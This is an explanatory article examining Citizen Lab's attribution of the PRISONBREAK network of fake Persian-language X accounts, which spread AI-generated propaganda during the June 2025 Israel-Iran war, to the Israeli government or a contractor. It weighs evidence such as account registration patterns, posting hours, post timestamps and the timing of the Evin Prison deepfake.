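# How Citizen Lab attributed the PRISONBREAK influence network to an Israeli government entity or contractor

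## What Citizen Lab concluded, and the war in which the network operated

Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto, gave the name PRISONBREAK to a network of 53 fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter). The accounts posed as ordinary Iranians, wrote in Persian and urged other Iranians to overthrow the Islamic Republic, often using video made or altered with artificial intelligence. Nearly all their posts date from January 2025 or later. The accounts posted throughout the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

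Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, judged that the most likely operator was an unidentified agency of the Israeli government, or a contractor "working under its close supervision". They also wrote that they "cannot conclusively attribute" the network, because outside researchers have no access to the account data that could confirm who ran it. They therefore ranked the possible operators by likelihood, without naming a specific ministry, military unit, company or person as the operator.

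Citizen Lab's description of the contractor varies. In the key findings, the contractor works under close supervision. In the opening summary, it is a firm working closely with the government, and in the conclusions, it is a private entity that the government hired. A closely supervised firm would take instructions throughout the work, while a hired firm might have had little more than a budget and a brief. The evidence doesn't show which arrangement applied, so the safest conclusion is the broadest one, that the Israeli state probably ran the operation or paid for it.

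Four of the report's five authors, Alberto Fittarelli, Maia Scott, Ron Deibert and Marcus Michaelsen, wrote for Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs. The fifth, Darren Linvill, co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University. His team spotted the first 37 accounts and passed them on. Citizen Lab published the work as Report No. 189, dated 2 October 2025. The web edition, which reorders the names to Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), is dated 14 October, but the report was public by 7 October, when the security writer Bruce Schneier blogged about it in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025).

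Some accounts date the finding to April 2026, probably because articles such as IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* described it alongside X posts of 21 April 2026 about a different project. That article dates Citizen Lab's report to 2 October 2025, and no separate assessment from April 2026 has been found.

### What attribution means

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target population believes or does, in this case by people hiding who they are. Attribution is the judgement of who is behind such an operation. Much of the press coverage confuses it with judgements about whether the content is fake and whether the accounts belong to one network. The three judgements rest on different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

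Judging whether content is fake means examining a particular picture, video or headline. Fittarelli and colleagues looked for errors typical of image generators, such as a body that blurs and loses its shape in a video of a queue at Iranian cash machines. They also asked the BBC about a screenshot of an article, supposedly from its Persian service, reporting that senior officials were fleeing the country, and the BBC said it had never published it. But an operation can also deceive with borrowed footage. On 23 June 2025 one PRISONBREAK account posted a clip of people chanting against Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, and presented it as a scene from its own neighbourhood. The Persian service of Voice of America, a US-affiliated broadcaster, had shared the same clip six days earlier. Honest people can also pass on a fabrication, as several news outlets did with the network's best-known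 product, a short and probably AI-generated video that appears to show the gate of Tehran's Evin Prison exploding.

Whether accounts form one network depends on how they behave. DFRLab's *Archimedes Ran Politically Charged Facebook Ads in Crisis-Torn Honduras* quotes Facebook's definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which covers accounts that work "together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing". When Facebook took down two Russian operations in May 2019, its head of cybersecurity policy stressed in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) that the company was acting on the accounts' behaviour, not on what they had posted. By that standard, a network of fake personas that posted only accurate news would still count.

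Neither judgement identifies the operator. Governments, exile groups and commercial firms can all invent personas, and anyone can buy the tools to make a convincing video. To show that a particular government runs a group of fake, coordinated accounts, an investigator needs evidence that this government could easily have produced and the other suspects could not. For PRISONBREAK, the main candidate for such evidence is the operator's apparent foreknowledge of an Israeli airstrike, so the attribution depends heavily on the course of the war.

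### The Twelve-Day War

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its aircraft struck military sites, nuclear facilities and infrastructure, and it killed senior commanders and scientists from the nuclear programme. Iran answered with ballistic missiles and drones. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, which is one reason that Washington later appears on the list of suspects. Iran then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed, on 24 June by Citizen Lab's dating and on 25 June in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025). (Readers who check the press coverage will also meet the year 2023 for the war and 24 June for the prison strike, both in CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*. Both are slips.)

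An Iranian government spokesperson said Israeli strikes killed 1,062 people. HRANA, a US-based Iranian rights group, counted 1,190 deaths, at least 436 of them civilians. Israel's foreign ministry reported 30 civilian deaths in Israel.

Israel's declared aim was to cripple Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Its targets grew to include oil facilities and the state broadcaster in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called on Iranians to stand up against their government. Observers began to ask whether Israel wanted to bring down the government.

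PRISONBREAK was pushing for that, and its posts followed the course of the fighting. On 13 June, as the first bombs fell, the accounts shared at least nine posts of supposed unrest and burning military vehicles. Two days later they told Iranians to empty their bank accounts, saying the regime was stealing the money. From 20 to 22 June they urged people to go out on their balconies at eight each evening and shout "Death to Khamenei". After the ceasefire, they cast doubt on it and told people to continue the uprising. Fittarelli and colleagues describe the activity as synchronised, at least in part, with the Israeli campaign. Most of this pattern is weak evidence about who ran the network, because anyone hostile to the Iranian government could have followed the news and matched posts to events day by day. The posts about Evin Prison are harder to explain this way.

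### The strike on Evin Prison

Evin is a walled compound of about 43 hectares in northern Tehran. The Shah's secret police, SAVAK, opened it in the 1970s, and it has been a symbol of the Islamic Republic's treatment of its opponents since the 1979 revolution, according to an Israel National News report from the day of the strike. Iran's Intelligence Ministry runs Section 209 of the prison, where it routinely detains dissidents. The inmates have also included dual and foreign nationals whom the government holds as bargaining chips with other states. Human Rights Watch reported that Evin held more than 1,500 prisoners at the time of the attack.

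Israeli aircraft bombed the compound on 23 June, between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. Tehran time. That time range comes from Human Rights Watch, whose researchers used satellite images, heat-detection data, early online posts and interviews with 22 people because Iran does not let independent rights groups visit. The attack came during visiting hours, and no one is known to have given a warning. The researchers found eight apparent impact sites, some of them hundreds of metres apart, and damage to the clinic, the central kitchen, the visitation hall and several wards. The bombs also wrecked the main southern entrance, including the gate shown exploding in the network's video, though that footage was probably synthetic.

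The accounts began posting about the strike while it was still under way, and soon afterwards they urged people in Tehran to go and free the prisoners, saying the area was safe. It was not, and the next day Iran's police announced that a bomb squad had removed two unexploded munitions from the prison grounds. No crowd came. Security forces took control of the site on the afternoon of the strike and moved the inmates to other jails.

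Iran's judiciary first put the death toll at 71 (Middle East Eye, *Iran says 71 killed in Israeli strike on Evin Prison*), then raised it to 80 on 9 July. Most of the victims the authorities have named were prison staff, including five social workers and 13 young men doing compulsory national service. A social worker's five-year-old son also died. Officials confirmed the deaths of five prisoners without naming them, and people with knowledge of the attack told Human Rights Watch that the true total was probably higher. A United Nations fact-finding mission has since also used the figure of 80. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council in March 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe Israel had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object (Farge, 2026, *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*).

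Israel openly acknowledged the strike. Defence Minister Israel Katz confirmed it on X at 1:21 p.m., about an hour after the bombing ended, and said Israel had targeted the prison for its role in government repression. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar described it as a response to Iranian attacks on Israeli civilians. In a briefing that evening, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) spokesman, Effie Defrin, called Evin "a symbol of oppression for the Iranian people" (IDF, 2025). He added that Iran had used the complex for intelligence work against Israel, including counter-espionage. Human Rights Watch noted that the military offered no evidence for this, and found no sign of a military target in the compound.

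Defrin also said in the briefing that 50 fighter jets had dropped more than 100 munitions on Tehran that day. The main targets were the command centres of the internal security forces and the Revolutionary Guards, including the headquarters of the Basij, the Guards' domestic militia. By the eleventh day of the war, Israel was openly bombing the institutions that keep the Iranian government in power, and it was explaining the strike on Evin by what the prison meant to Iranians. A campaign telling Tehran's residents to march on Evin and open the cells closely fits that explanation. The fit is only suggestive, because many Iranians had seen the prison the same way for decades and an opposition group would have chosen the same slogan.

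### Israeli firms that sell influence operations

Fittarelli and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about influence operations that Israeli agencies run themselves. Israeli companies that sell such operations are much better documented. In May 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events run from Israel, mostly aimed at audiences in African countries including Nigeria, Senegal and Togo. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel*, reports that the operators had posed as locals and local news organisations. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World* identifies the company involved as Archimedes Group, a political marketing firm. Team Jorge sold similar services, and both firms advertised current or past connections to Israeli intelligence. A third company, STOIC of Tel Aviv, is a closer parallel to PRISONBREAK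 because its presumed client was the Israeli government. CyberScoop reported that in 2024 Meta and OpenAI flagged STOIC as the source of much of a campaign that used fake accounts to promote Israel's position on Gaza to American and Canadian users. The business has continued since then. Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026), which Fittarelli and Scott co-wrote, describes another Israeli firm, BlackCore, that trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched their own operation.

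Citizen Lab ties none of these companies to PRISONBREAK, but their existence makes it sensible to treat "the government or a contractor" as a single suspect. A state that hires such a firm gets trained staff and ready-made accounts. David Agranovich, who works on disrupting these networks at Meta, told CyberScoop that commercial services give governments access to influence capabilities "while hiding the client who's behind them". Someone studying the accounts from outside would probably see much the same thing whether government employees or contractors ran them. But Archimedes Group and Team Jorge sold their services to clients around the world, so even proof that an Israeli company ran the 53 accounts would leave open who had paid for them.

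## How the accounts were shown to be one coordinated network

Investigators found the network through the video of the exploding prison gate. Several X accounts were interacting with the clip, and Linvill's team at Clemson assembled a set of 37 accounts that shared five traits. They posted during the same hours of the day. They used the Twitter Web App, X's website, which is less common than its phone apps. They used other people's pictures for their profiles, always ones in which the person shown could not be identified, and their biographies gave no identifying details. They posted the same material, including identical strings of hashtags. All of them were created in 2023, but almost all were inactive until January 2025.

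Fittarelli and colleagues extended the set from the first 37 accounts to the 53 in their appendix. They collected the accounts' public details by hand, including creation dates, biographies, pictures, followers and partly masked email addresses. They relied on Clemson's access to X data to count posts in bulk. They don't explain what an account had to share with the first 37 to be added.

Without the rule used to select the accounts, it is unclear how much their shared traits prove. Anyone who gathers accounts by looking for a trait will find that trait throughout the collection. If Linvill's team searched for accounts that were created in 2023 and became active in January 2025, their shared history adds little evidence of coordination. It is much stronger evidence if the team noticed it only after grouping the accounts by what they posted. The order is unclear from the published account.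 The email addresses are better evidence in this respect because they are not among the five traits.

The total of 53 is also slightly uncertain. Fittarelli and colleagues write that every confirmed account was created between February and December 2023, but their appendix lists @NPiruzi as joining in February 2025. Unless that is a typo for February 2023, @NPiruzi was created after the network had started posting. The appendix also omits @nnikafaz43, which the researchers call a PRISONBREAK account when they discuss one of its videos. These look like editing slips, and adding or removing one account would change any of the proportions below by only about two percentage points.

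### Registration and dormancy

Most of the accounts joined X in two short periods of 2023. According to the appendix, 13 of the 53 joined in March and April, 23 in August, and nine in September. Only about 0.5% of the network's estimated total output dates from before 2025, and all of it was reposts. Original posts began in January 2025, and activity peaked notably several times in the following months, including in March.

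Some fifty accounts that had been silent all began posting within the same few months, in support of the same cause. Fittarelli and colleagues suggest that they may have been responding to a specific directive. This timing is much harder to explain innocently than the accounts' creation in 2023 or their early silence. Iran's "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests ran through 2022 and into 2023 and could have prompted a wave of new anonymous Persian-language accounts, and many people open an account only to read.

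The accounts' joining dates don't reliably show when the operation began. The researchers conclude that the network has conducted an influence operation since 2023, but their figures show only that someone registered the accounts then. An operator who bought ready-made accounts from a dealer at the end of 2024 would have had accounts with the same joining dates and the same long period of inactivity.

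The email addresses tie the accounts together more closely. About half the accounts, including @KarNiloufar, which posted the Evin video, were registered with an address whose domain appears in masked form as @b********.***. The visible first letter rules out Gmail, Outlook and Hotmail. If each asterisk stands for exactly one character, as the researchers also seem to assume, the name before the dot has nine characters, one too few for btinternet.com, a well-known British provider. The researchers could not identify the domain and describe it as possibly obscure or proprietary, meaning that the operators may have owned it.

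The same masked email domain appears on roughly 26 of the 53 accounts, which makes two explanations other than coordination less plausible. One is that the account holders used a small webmail service popular with Iranians. The other is that the accounts used several different domains, since any nine-character name beginning with "b" and ending in a three-letter suffix would look the same behind the mask.

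The joining dates also suggest, though Fittarelli and colleagues don't remark on it, that one person or firm registered the accounts with the masked domain. @KarNiloufar joined in February 2023, and the appendix has only one other account from that month. Most of the accounts with the masked domain must therefore have joined later, so the same email provider was used in at least two rounds of registration. Whoever registered them may have been a dealer rather than the eventual operator, and a dealer could have sold accounts with the same kind of address to several customers. The case that one team also ran the accounts in 2025 therefore depends on what they did once they were active.

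### Office hours, desktop computers and borrowed faces

Fittarelli and colleagues counted the network's posts by hour of the day and reported the totals in UTC (the international reference time) and Tehran time. The table adds the Israeli equivalents, which vary by season because Israel changes its clocks.

| Network activity | UTC | Tehran | Israel, winter time | Israel, summer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
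| Posting starts to rise | 06:00 | 09:30 | 08:00 | 09:00 |
| Posting rises sharply | 07:00 | 10:30 | 09:00 | 10:00 |
| Posting starts to fall | 15:00 | 18:30 | 17:00 | 18:00 |
| Near silence begins | 21:00 | 00:30 | 23:00 | 00:00 |

The researchers think this pattern reflects the working day of a professional team and say it doesn't fit a community of real users posting "at random times of the day". That comparison is weak, since real users sleep and many go to work, so they don't post at random times either. A better benchmark would be the hourly pattern of other Persian-language accounts that post about politics, which the researchers don't publish. The evening decline is probably the most informative part of the pattern, because it starts at 6:30 p.m. in Tehran, when many people with jobs would presumably have more time for social media.

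At least 75% of the posts came through X's website. Anyone can check this for a single post by opening it in a browser and using the developer tools to see which application sent it. Fittarelli and colleagues infer that a team worked at workstations, with each member assigned one or more accounts, and note that earlier investigations have used the same signal to find influence operations. They call the use of the website "almost exclusive", which is too strong, since up to a quarter of the posts may have come from somewhere else. An innocent user might also prefer a laptop, or open the website in a phone's browser. It would also help to know what share of ordinary Persian-language political posts come through the website. A figure of 75% would be unusual but not astonishing if the normal rate were a third, and very hard to explain by innocent use if it were 5%.

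Of the 53 profile photos, 30 hide the face partly or completely. This alone is very weak evidence of deception, because an Iranian who calls for the overthrow of the government has good reason to hide her face. The origin of the pictures is stronger evidence. Reverse image searches found a large majority of them on Pinterest, a photo-sharing site, and two on stock photo sites. One account, @jamsheidrezvani, used a stock photo as its portrait. A frightened dissident might also borrow a picture, but dozens of dissidents would be less likely to do so while also giving no identifying details, opening their accounts in the same year and being active at the same hours.

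### What the accounts posted

Much of the coordination is visible in the posts. The accounts used the same strings of hashtags and constantly reposted each other. At least nine reposted, quoted or replied to posts with AI-generated photos of Khamenei in an ambulance, which originally came from @azad_leylaas, another account in the network. Fittarelli and colleagues found this mutual resharing on nearly all the accounts, especially with material that was probably AI-generated. This behaviour alone would fit a group of committed activists, since real movements also agree on hashtags and boost their friends' posts, but the fabrications are much harder to explain that way.

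The "8 o'clock cry" campaign of 20 to 22 June 2025 is the best example. Shouting slogans from balconies at night is an established form of protest in Iran, and the accounts tried to show that it was happening again. Over those three days, they shared at least nine videos and 23 posts of people supposedly taking part. Almost all the videos are low quality, and none clearly shows the people shouting.

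At least some of the videos were doctored. On the evening of 20 June, @Sepideh7895 posted a grainy clip that appears to have been filmed off another screen. The picture loops several times, but the sound plays once and is a shortened, processed version of the chanting in a clip that Voice of America had shared on 17 June. About 13 minutes later, @feridounazari posted a more crudely edited video. The chanting stops at nine seconds while the picture continues, somebody speaks in the background at ten seconds, and the chanting starts again at 12. The researchers think the speaker was the person making the video. They could not find either clip anywhere else online and concluded that the operators had probably made them. At least seven PRISONBREAK accounts reposted @Sepideh7895's clip.

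Other clips showed scenes that somebody else had filmed. On 21 June @amirhosstav posted a clip of chanting, supposedly from the user's own neighbourhood, but an account outside the network had posted the same scene six days earlier. The PRISONBREAK version has a tighter crop and stronger colours, but the roof, light source, foliage and antenna all match. On the evening of 23 June, two more accounts presented other people's footage as their own, less than four minutes apart. They used different clips, one of which was the Voice of America footage. Fittarelli and colleagues could not verify the original videos either, so the chanting may or may not have been real. But all three accounts falsely claimed to have filmed it, which is unlikely to be a mistake, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for two unconnected people to make the same false claim within four minutes.

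The accounts also used the names of news organisations. On 16 June @KarNiloufar posted the fake BBC Persian screenshot about 90 fleeing officials. The account added that the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes, which would explain why nobody else could find it. Two fake BBC videos followed on 25 and 26 June. One was a summary of the war that focused on traffic jams and fuel shortages and suggested that the regime's allies had deserted it. The other, a supposed daily round-up of attacks on the "regime's repressive forces", included the network's own Evin video. The BBC told the researchers that it had made neither video. Two other posts attributed headlines to Afkar News, an Iranian site, but their links led to no article. The researchers found no archived copies of those pages, so the headlines were probably fabricated, though there is a small chance that the site had published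 something and removed it.

After the ceasefire, the operators turned to Iran's water and electricity shortages. The country had been in drought for five years, and in July officials warned that Tehran's water could run out within weeks. One video quoted a real water expert, Banafsheh Zahraei, on when one of the capital's main dams would run dry. Other posts were caricatures, such as an AI-made video of Khamenei stealing water from a baby, and another in which water bottles wired to a timer explode like a bomb.

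The most elaborate item from this period was a music video that several PRISONBREAK accounts shared in August 2025. In it, the singer Shervin Hajipour appears to perform a new version of "Baraye", his 2022 song about life under the Islamic Republic, which became the anthem of the protest movement. Two other well-known musicians, Mehdi Yarrahi and the rapper Toomaj Salehi, appear to perform with him. All three live in Iran and have been in prison for supporting the protests. A court sentenced Salehi to death in 2024, but the sentence was later overturned. The new lyrics include a direct call for revolution and complaints about the water crisis. The video has common faults of AI generation: the simulated Hajipour walks backwards, crowds slide along as a single block, and Salehi's neck tattoo appears twice in one shot and disappears in another.

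The video came from a YouTube channel called "The War of Life", which opened on 13 August and uploaded the song the same day. PRISONBREAK accounts were sharing it on X by the next day. The channel's only other upload was a short extract of the song. The timing gives reason to suspect that the network's operators also created the channel, but doesn't prove it. The operators showed little concern for the people they claimed to support, since they made it look as if the song's call for an uprising came from three singers whom the Iranian authorities had already jailed and could easily jail again.

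### A small audience

To get these posts seen, the operators shared them in X Communities, discussion groups where a post can reach members who don't follow its author. PRISONBREAK accounts posted in several groups that oppose the Iranian government, including the Iranian Youth Union (6,700 members), "Jina Mahsa | Iran's Revolution" (5,400) and the Constitutionalist Association (2,900). They also used a Persian-language "Follow Back" group, whose 17,600 members promise to follow one another. In some posts, the operators tagged broadcasters such as BBC Persian, Voice of America's Persian service and Iran International, apparently hoping that a journalist would pick them up.

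The "8 o'clock cry" videos got between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, well above what the accounts' posts normally got. But even a post with more than 25,000 views drew few likes or replies. Fittarelli and colleagues suspect that the operators paid to promote some of their posts, which would help explain this gap. On YouTube, the song had 466 views and the channel had 287 subscribers when they wrote their report.

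Fittarelli was blunter about the campaign on a podcast in November 2025. According to Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), he called it "completely artificial, completely synthetic" and said it "never had any traction in real life". The weak response is more relevant to the harm the network did than to who ran it, since many sincere people on X also have no audience. But it is evidence against the accounts being part of a popular movement, which would have supplied some readers.

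### Why the signs point to one operator

Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that the network is coordinated and inauthentic, and say that a professional team "almost certainly" ran it. The first judgement is well supported. Each sign has a different innocent explanation, whereas a single team with a stock of prepared accounts would explain them all. Fear of arrest would explain the hidden faces but not the email domain. The domain could simply belong to a popular webmail service, but that would not explain more than a year of silence. A volunteer campaign would explain the hashtags, the reposting and perhaps even the start in January, but volunteers would not normally open accounts and leave them idle until then, or claim to live in neighbourhoods that don't exist.

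The evidence for calling the network "professional" is weaker. The working hours and the use of desktop computers fit a paid staff, and some of the videos took effort, but others were so careless that their maker's voice can be heard. An exile organisation with an office and a few employees could have kept the same hours and made the same mistakes. In that case the accounts would still be fake and coordinated, but their operator would not be a government.

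Almost nothing in the evidence so far helps to identify a country. Dormant accounts, stolen portraits and mutual reposting are standard practice in influence operations. The use of Persian shows only that the operator could hire Persian speakers, which organisations outside Iran can also do because there are large Iranian communities abroad.

Account behaviour can sometimes indicate which country a network is run from. Schneier's *Iranian Blackout Affected Misinformation Campaigns* (2025) noted that dozens of X accounts promoting Scottish independence went dark during an internet blackout in Iran. One of his readers reasonably objected that a single event proves little, but the UK Defence Journal has since reported that the accounts went silent during several Iranian shutdowns. In March 2026, Murray and Linvill's *From Texas to Tehran* described a network of at least 62 accounts affiliated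 with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, some of which claimed to be in Scotland. Unlike stolen photos, which aren't tied to a place in this way, the blackouts are good evidence of location because they cut off people in Iran and left people in Scotland online.

The PRISONBREAK accounts claimed to be in Iran, and the June blackout offered a way to check that claim, but Fittarelli and colleagues don't compare the network's output with the outage. If the accounts had kept posting at their usual rate during the blackout, it would suggest the operators were outside the country, though it would not show where.

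### Working hours and nationality

The posting hours are the only habit that gives some evidence of location. Fittarelli and colleagues say that they approximately match a working day in Iran and fit even better in UTC+3, the time zone of most of the Middle East, Eastern Europe and parts of East Africa. They include Israel in that zone, but Israel is on UTC+2 in winter, and the network was active for more than two months before the clocks changed in 2025. A working day of eight to five or nine to six fits Israel in either season, but it would fit Turkey or Saudi Arabia equally well. The same hours could also have come from a team in Iran that started at half past nine or ten, or from a night shift almost anywhere.

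The report does not include two further tests that could have narrowed this down using the time stamps the researchers already had for their hourly count.

One test is to check which days of the week the accounts were quiet. Israel's weekend is Friday and Saturday, and Sunday is an ordinary working day (Green Prophet, *Iran considers shifting its weekend to match the west*, 2024). Iran's weekend is Thursday and Friday. Its parliament voted in May 2024 to move the weekend to Friday and Saturday, but the Guardian Council, which vets Iranian laws, rejected the change (Washington Institute, *Iran's Debate about Weekends Highlights Tehran's Ideological Constraints*). On 5 March 2025, parliament voted to keep Thursday and Friday, with government offices open from Saturday to Wednesday (Otagh Iran Online, *Parliament votes for Thursdays to become Iran's second weekend day*, 2025). That bill still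 needed the council's approval. Thursday is the less reliable day for this test because the bill was meant to end half-day work on Thursdays (Iran Times, *Majlis Makes Weekend Thursday-Friday*, 2025), and it did not directly set the weekend for private firms.

Saturday would be the most useful day to check, because a team on the Israeli work week should be off while one on the Iranian work week should be back at work. Sundays would help distinguish both from a team in Europe or North America. This test would not distinguish Israel from its Arab neighbours, many of which also rest on Friday and Saturday.

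Fittarelli and colleagues published a chart of the network's activity over time, but to make it easier to read they left out the dates on which the accounts posted nothing, which are the dates needed for this test. The posts they link to provide a small sample instead. From 25 June onwards, after the war had ended, the dated archive links to PRISONBREAK posts fall on seven different days. Two are Thursdays, one is a Sunday, and none is a Friday or a Saturday. This matches the Israeli working week, but it's very weak evidence, because seven days picked at random would all miss Friday and Saturday about one time in ten, and the researchers chose these posts for their content. During the war the accounts also posted on Fridays and Saturdays, as any team covering a war would be expected to.

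The other test is whether the working day moved in March. Israel put its clocks forward an hour on 28 March 2025, as Ynetnews' *Israel switching to daylight saving time* (2025) reported in advance. Iran did not, because it no longer changes its clocks. Eggert's *2022b release of tz code and data available* (2022), a notice about the time zone database that many computers use to keep local time, announced that Iran would stop for good after 21 September 2022. Kharazi's *Request for Update* (2025), posted to the database's mailing list in May 2025, confirmed that Iran stays on UTC+3:30 all year.

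If the operators started work at nine every morning in Israel, their first posts would appear at about 07:00 UTC until 27 March and at about 06:00 UTC from then on. The UTC times would not change for a team in Tehran. The researchers' chart combines all the months, so it can't show such a shift. Posting on the chart starts to rise at 06:00 and rises sharply at 07:00, which roughly fits a mixture of the two schedules. A team that never changed its clocks, and whose members arrived over the course of an hour, would produce the same pattern.

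Splitting the data at 28 March would distinguish between these possibilities. If the working day moved an hour earlier in UTC, that would be strong evidence against Iran, and also against Turkey and Saudi Arabia, which stay on UTC+3 all year. The shift would not single out Israel, because most of Eastern Europe changed its clocks on the same weekend.

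## The timing of the Evin Prison posts

The attribution relies most on the network's posts of 23 June 2025. The network published a fabricated video of the attack on Evin Prison less than an hour after the first bomb fell. Fittarelli and colleagues think the operators could hardly have done this without knowing about the strike beforehand.

### The morning of 23 June

All times are in Tehran time (UTC+3:30). Human Rights Watch put the bombing between 11:17 and 12:18. At 11:52, @kavehhhame reported an explosion at Evin, the earliest mention of the attack that Fittarelli and colleagues found in the network. Thirteen minutes later, @KarNiloufar posted the Evin video. Within a minute of that post, an account outside the network posted what appears to be real footage of the aftermath, the first the researchers could find on X.

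| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | First strike on the prison compound |
| 11:52:36 | @kavehhhame reports an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05:43 | @KarNiloufar posts the Evin video |
| 12:06:37 | An account outside the network posts footage of the aftermath |
| 12:09 | A PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard the explosions |
| 12:18 | Last strike on the compound |
| 12:33 | Another PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard them |
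| 12:36 | The network starts telling people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |
| 13:05:34 | @KarNiloufar posts a second, edited video |

The calls to free the prisoners came with an assurance that "the attack will end now". The bombing had already stopped 18 minutes before the calls began, and anyone who wanted a crowd at the gates would have said the same. The assurance therefore need not reflect inside knowledge of Israel's plans, although it sounds as if it does and no further strike on the prison followed. People at the prison were much less sure that the attack was over. Keyvan Mohtadi, a former political prisoner who was there that day, recalls that even the firefighters feared a second attack, in an account shared by the Facebook user Chamsai (2025).

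Almost nobody saw any of these posts except the second video, which combined AI-generated images with apparently real footage of security officials abusing detainees. Its caption urged people to go to the prison. It reached 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, helped by several reposts from the network. Iran International's *Israel targets administrative sections of Iran’s Evin Prison, no casualties among inmates* (2025) mentions relatives of political prisoners and worried residents trying to get to Evin that day. They had an obvious reason to go even if they hadn't seen the posts on X.

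Some press accounts get the order wrong. IBTimes UK reports that the network posted the deepfake video at 11:52, which merges @kavehhhame's post with @KarNiloufar's. This error shortens the time available to make the video by 13 minutes, so foreknowledge looks more certain than it is. CyberScoop gives the correct sequence. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* states that the clip circulated "within minutes of the attack", which is also too early if the attack began at 11:17, almost 49 minutes before the video was posted.

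### How to check the times

Fittarelli and colleagues published a screenshot of the video post's metadata showing the time as 08:35:43 UTC. The web address of every X post ends in a number that encodes when X created the post, so readers can work out the time themselves. Twitter announced this format, the "snowflake ID", in 2010. The number has 64 binary digits. The last 22 identify the machine that issued the number and distinguish posts it handled in the same millisecond. The digits before them count milliseconds from Twitter's chosen starting point, which is in the early hours of 4 November 2010.

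To recover the time, divide the number by 2^22 (which is 4,194,304), drop the remainder and add the starting point:

milliseconds since 1 January 1970 = floor(ID / 2^22) + 1288834974657

The number of the post with the Evin video is 1937067028885770497. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Dividing by 4,194,304 and rounding down gives 461,832,768,651.
2. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives 1,750,667,743,308 milliseconds, or about 1,750,667,743 seconds, since the start of 1970.
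3. Midnight UTC at the start of 23 June 2025 was 1,750,636,800 seconds after the same point. The difference is 30,943 seconds, or 8 hours, 35 minutes and 43 seconds.

The post therefore went up at 08:35:43 UTC, which is 12:05:43 in Tehran. The same calculation gives the other times in the table that include seconds.

An outside record also matches the formula. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm in wars, logged a post by the X user hoseinrazzagh (2025) at 08:43:27 UTC that day. The formula gives exactly the same time for that post's ID, 1937068973994000795.

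The timestamps show when posts appeared, but not when somebody made the video or when a bomb hit the gate. Strikes hit the compound between 11:17 and 12:18, and the gate could have exploded at any point in that period. If the bomb hit the gate after 12:05:43, the network published a picture of the explosion before it happened, which would come close to proving foreknowledge. The exact time of the blast would therefore be one of the most useful facts an investigator could add.

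### A 2023 photograph and a convincing fake

The six-second clip looks like grainy black-and-white footage from a security camera. The gate explodes just before the two-second mark. Taouk and Hair (2025), writing for the fact-checking team of Australia's ABC News, noticed that the straight lines of a door then wobble oddly, and that the camera label, "CAMERA 07", is in English, although Iran's main language is Persian.

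Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the deepfake detection company GetReal, said the clip's quality was too poor for proper forensic analysis but doubted that it was real. GetReal's team found a 2023 photograph of the entrance that matches the first frame, including shrubs that are "oddly bare for summertime". Farid thought it more likely that someone had fed this photograph to an image-to-video generator. These tools use a still picture as the opening frame and generate the movement that follows, which would explain the match.

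*Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, separately compared the photograph with the clip. DW found the photograph in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023 and thought it probably came from an X post from January 2023. In both the photograph and the clip, the same tiles are missing from the left side of the entrance and the same shrubs have no leaves. Iranian news agencies' pictures of the real damage show trees and bushes in full leaf.

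Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, also concluded that the clip was probably AI-made. Both work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, and its panel of deepfake experts agreed. Alimardani and Gregory date the source image to an article from 2021, not 2023, though the photograph may have appeared in both places. Either way, it had been online for about two years or more, and anyone could have downloaded it.

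BBC Persian also flagged the video as fabricated. Together, these findings make it very likely that the clip is synthetic. The match with the photograph is the strongest evidence, because heavy compression has removed most of the finer traces that a forensic test could detect. None of the findings shows which tool was used or who used it.

The fake video fooled the BBC, Sky News, the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD, which all used or referred to it. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, contributed to this by sharing it about an hour after @KarNiloufar did. Several of the outlets later removed it, and the New York Times added a note that the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated". The mistake was easy to make because the attack and the damage to the gate were real, and people expect poor picture quality from a security camera.

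### The argument for foreknowledge

Fittarelli and colleagues don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. The network posted a fabricated video of the attack while the attack was still going on.
2. A team that first heard of the attack once it had begun would have been very unlikely to make and post such a video in time.
3. The operators therefore probably prepared the video beforehand.
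4. They would have prepared it only if they knew that Israel was going to bomb the prison.
5. Someone with access to Israel's military plans therefore probably ran the network or was instructing it.

Citizen Lab reasons the same way about the second video, which it says has "the hallmarks of professional editing" and appeared within an hour of the last strike.

Citizen Lab's researchers acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove foreknowledge. When they consider other governments as suspects, they call it "conceivable" that a professional group made the content quickly and without advance notice, but they think foreknowledge is more likely. They are firmer in their conclusions, where they call it "technically possible" but "highly unlikely" that a third party without advance knowledge could have prepared and posted the content in so short a time. They don't estimate how long the work would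 have taken, so readers can't tell which wording fits the evidence better.

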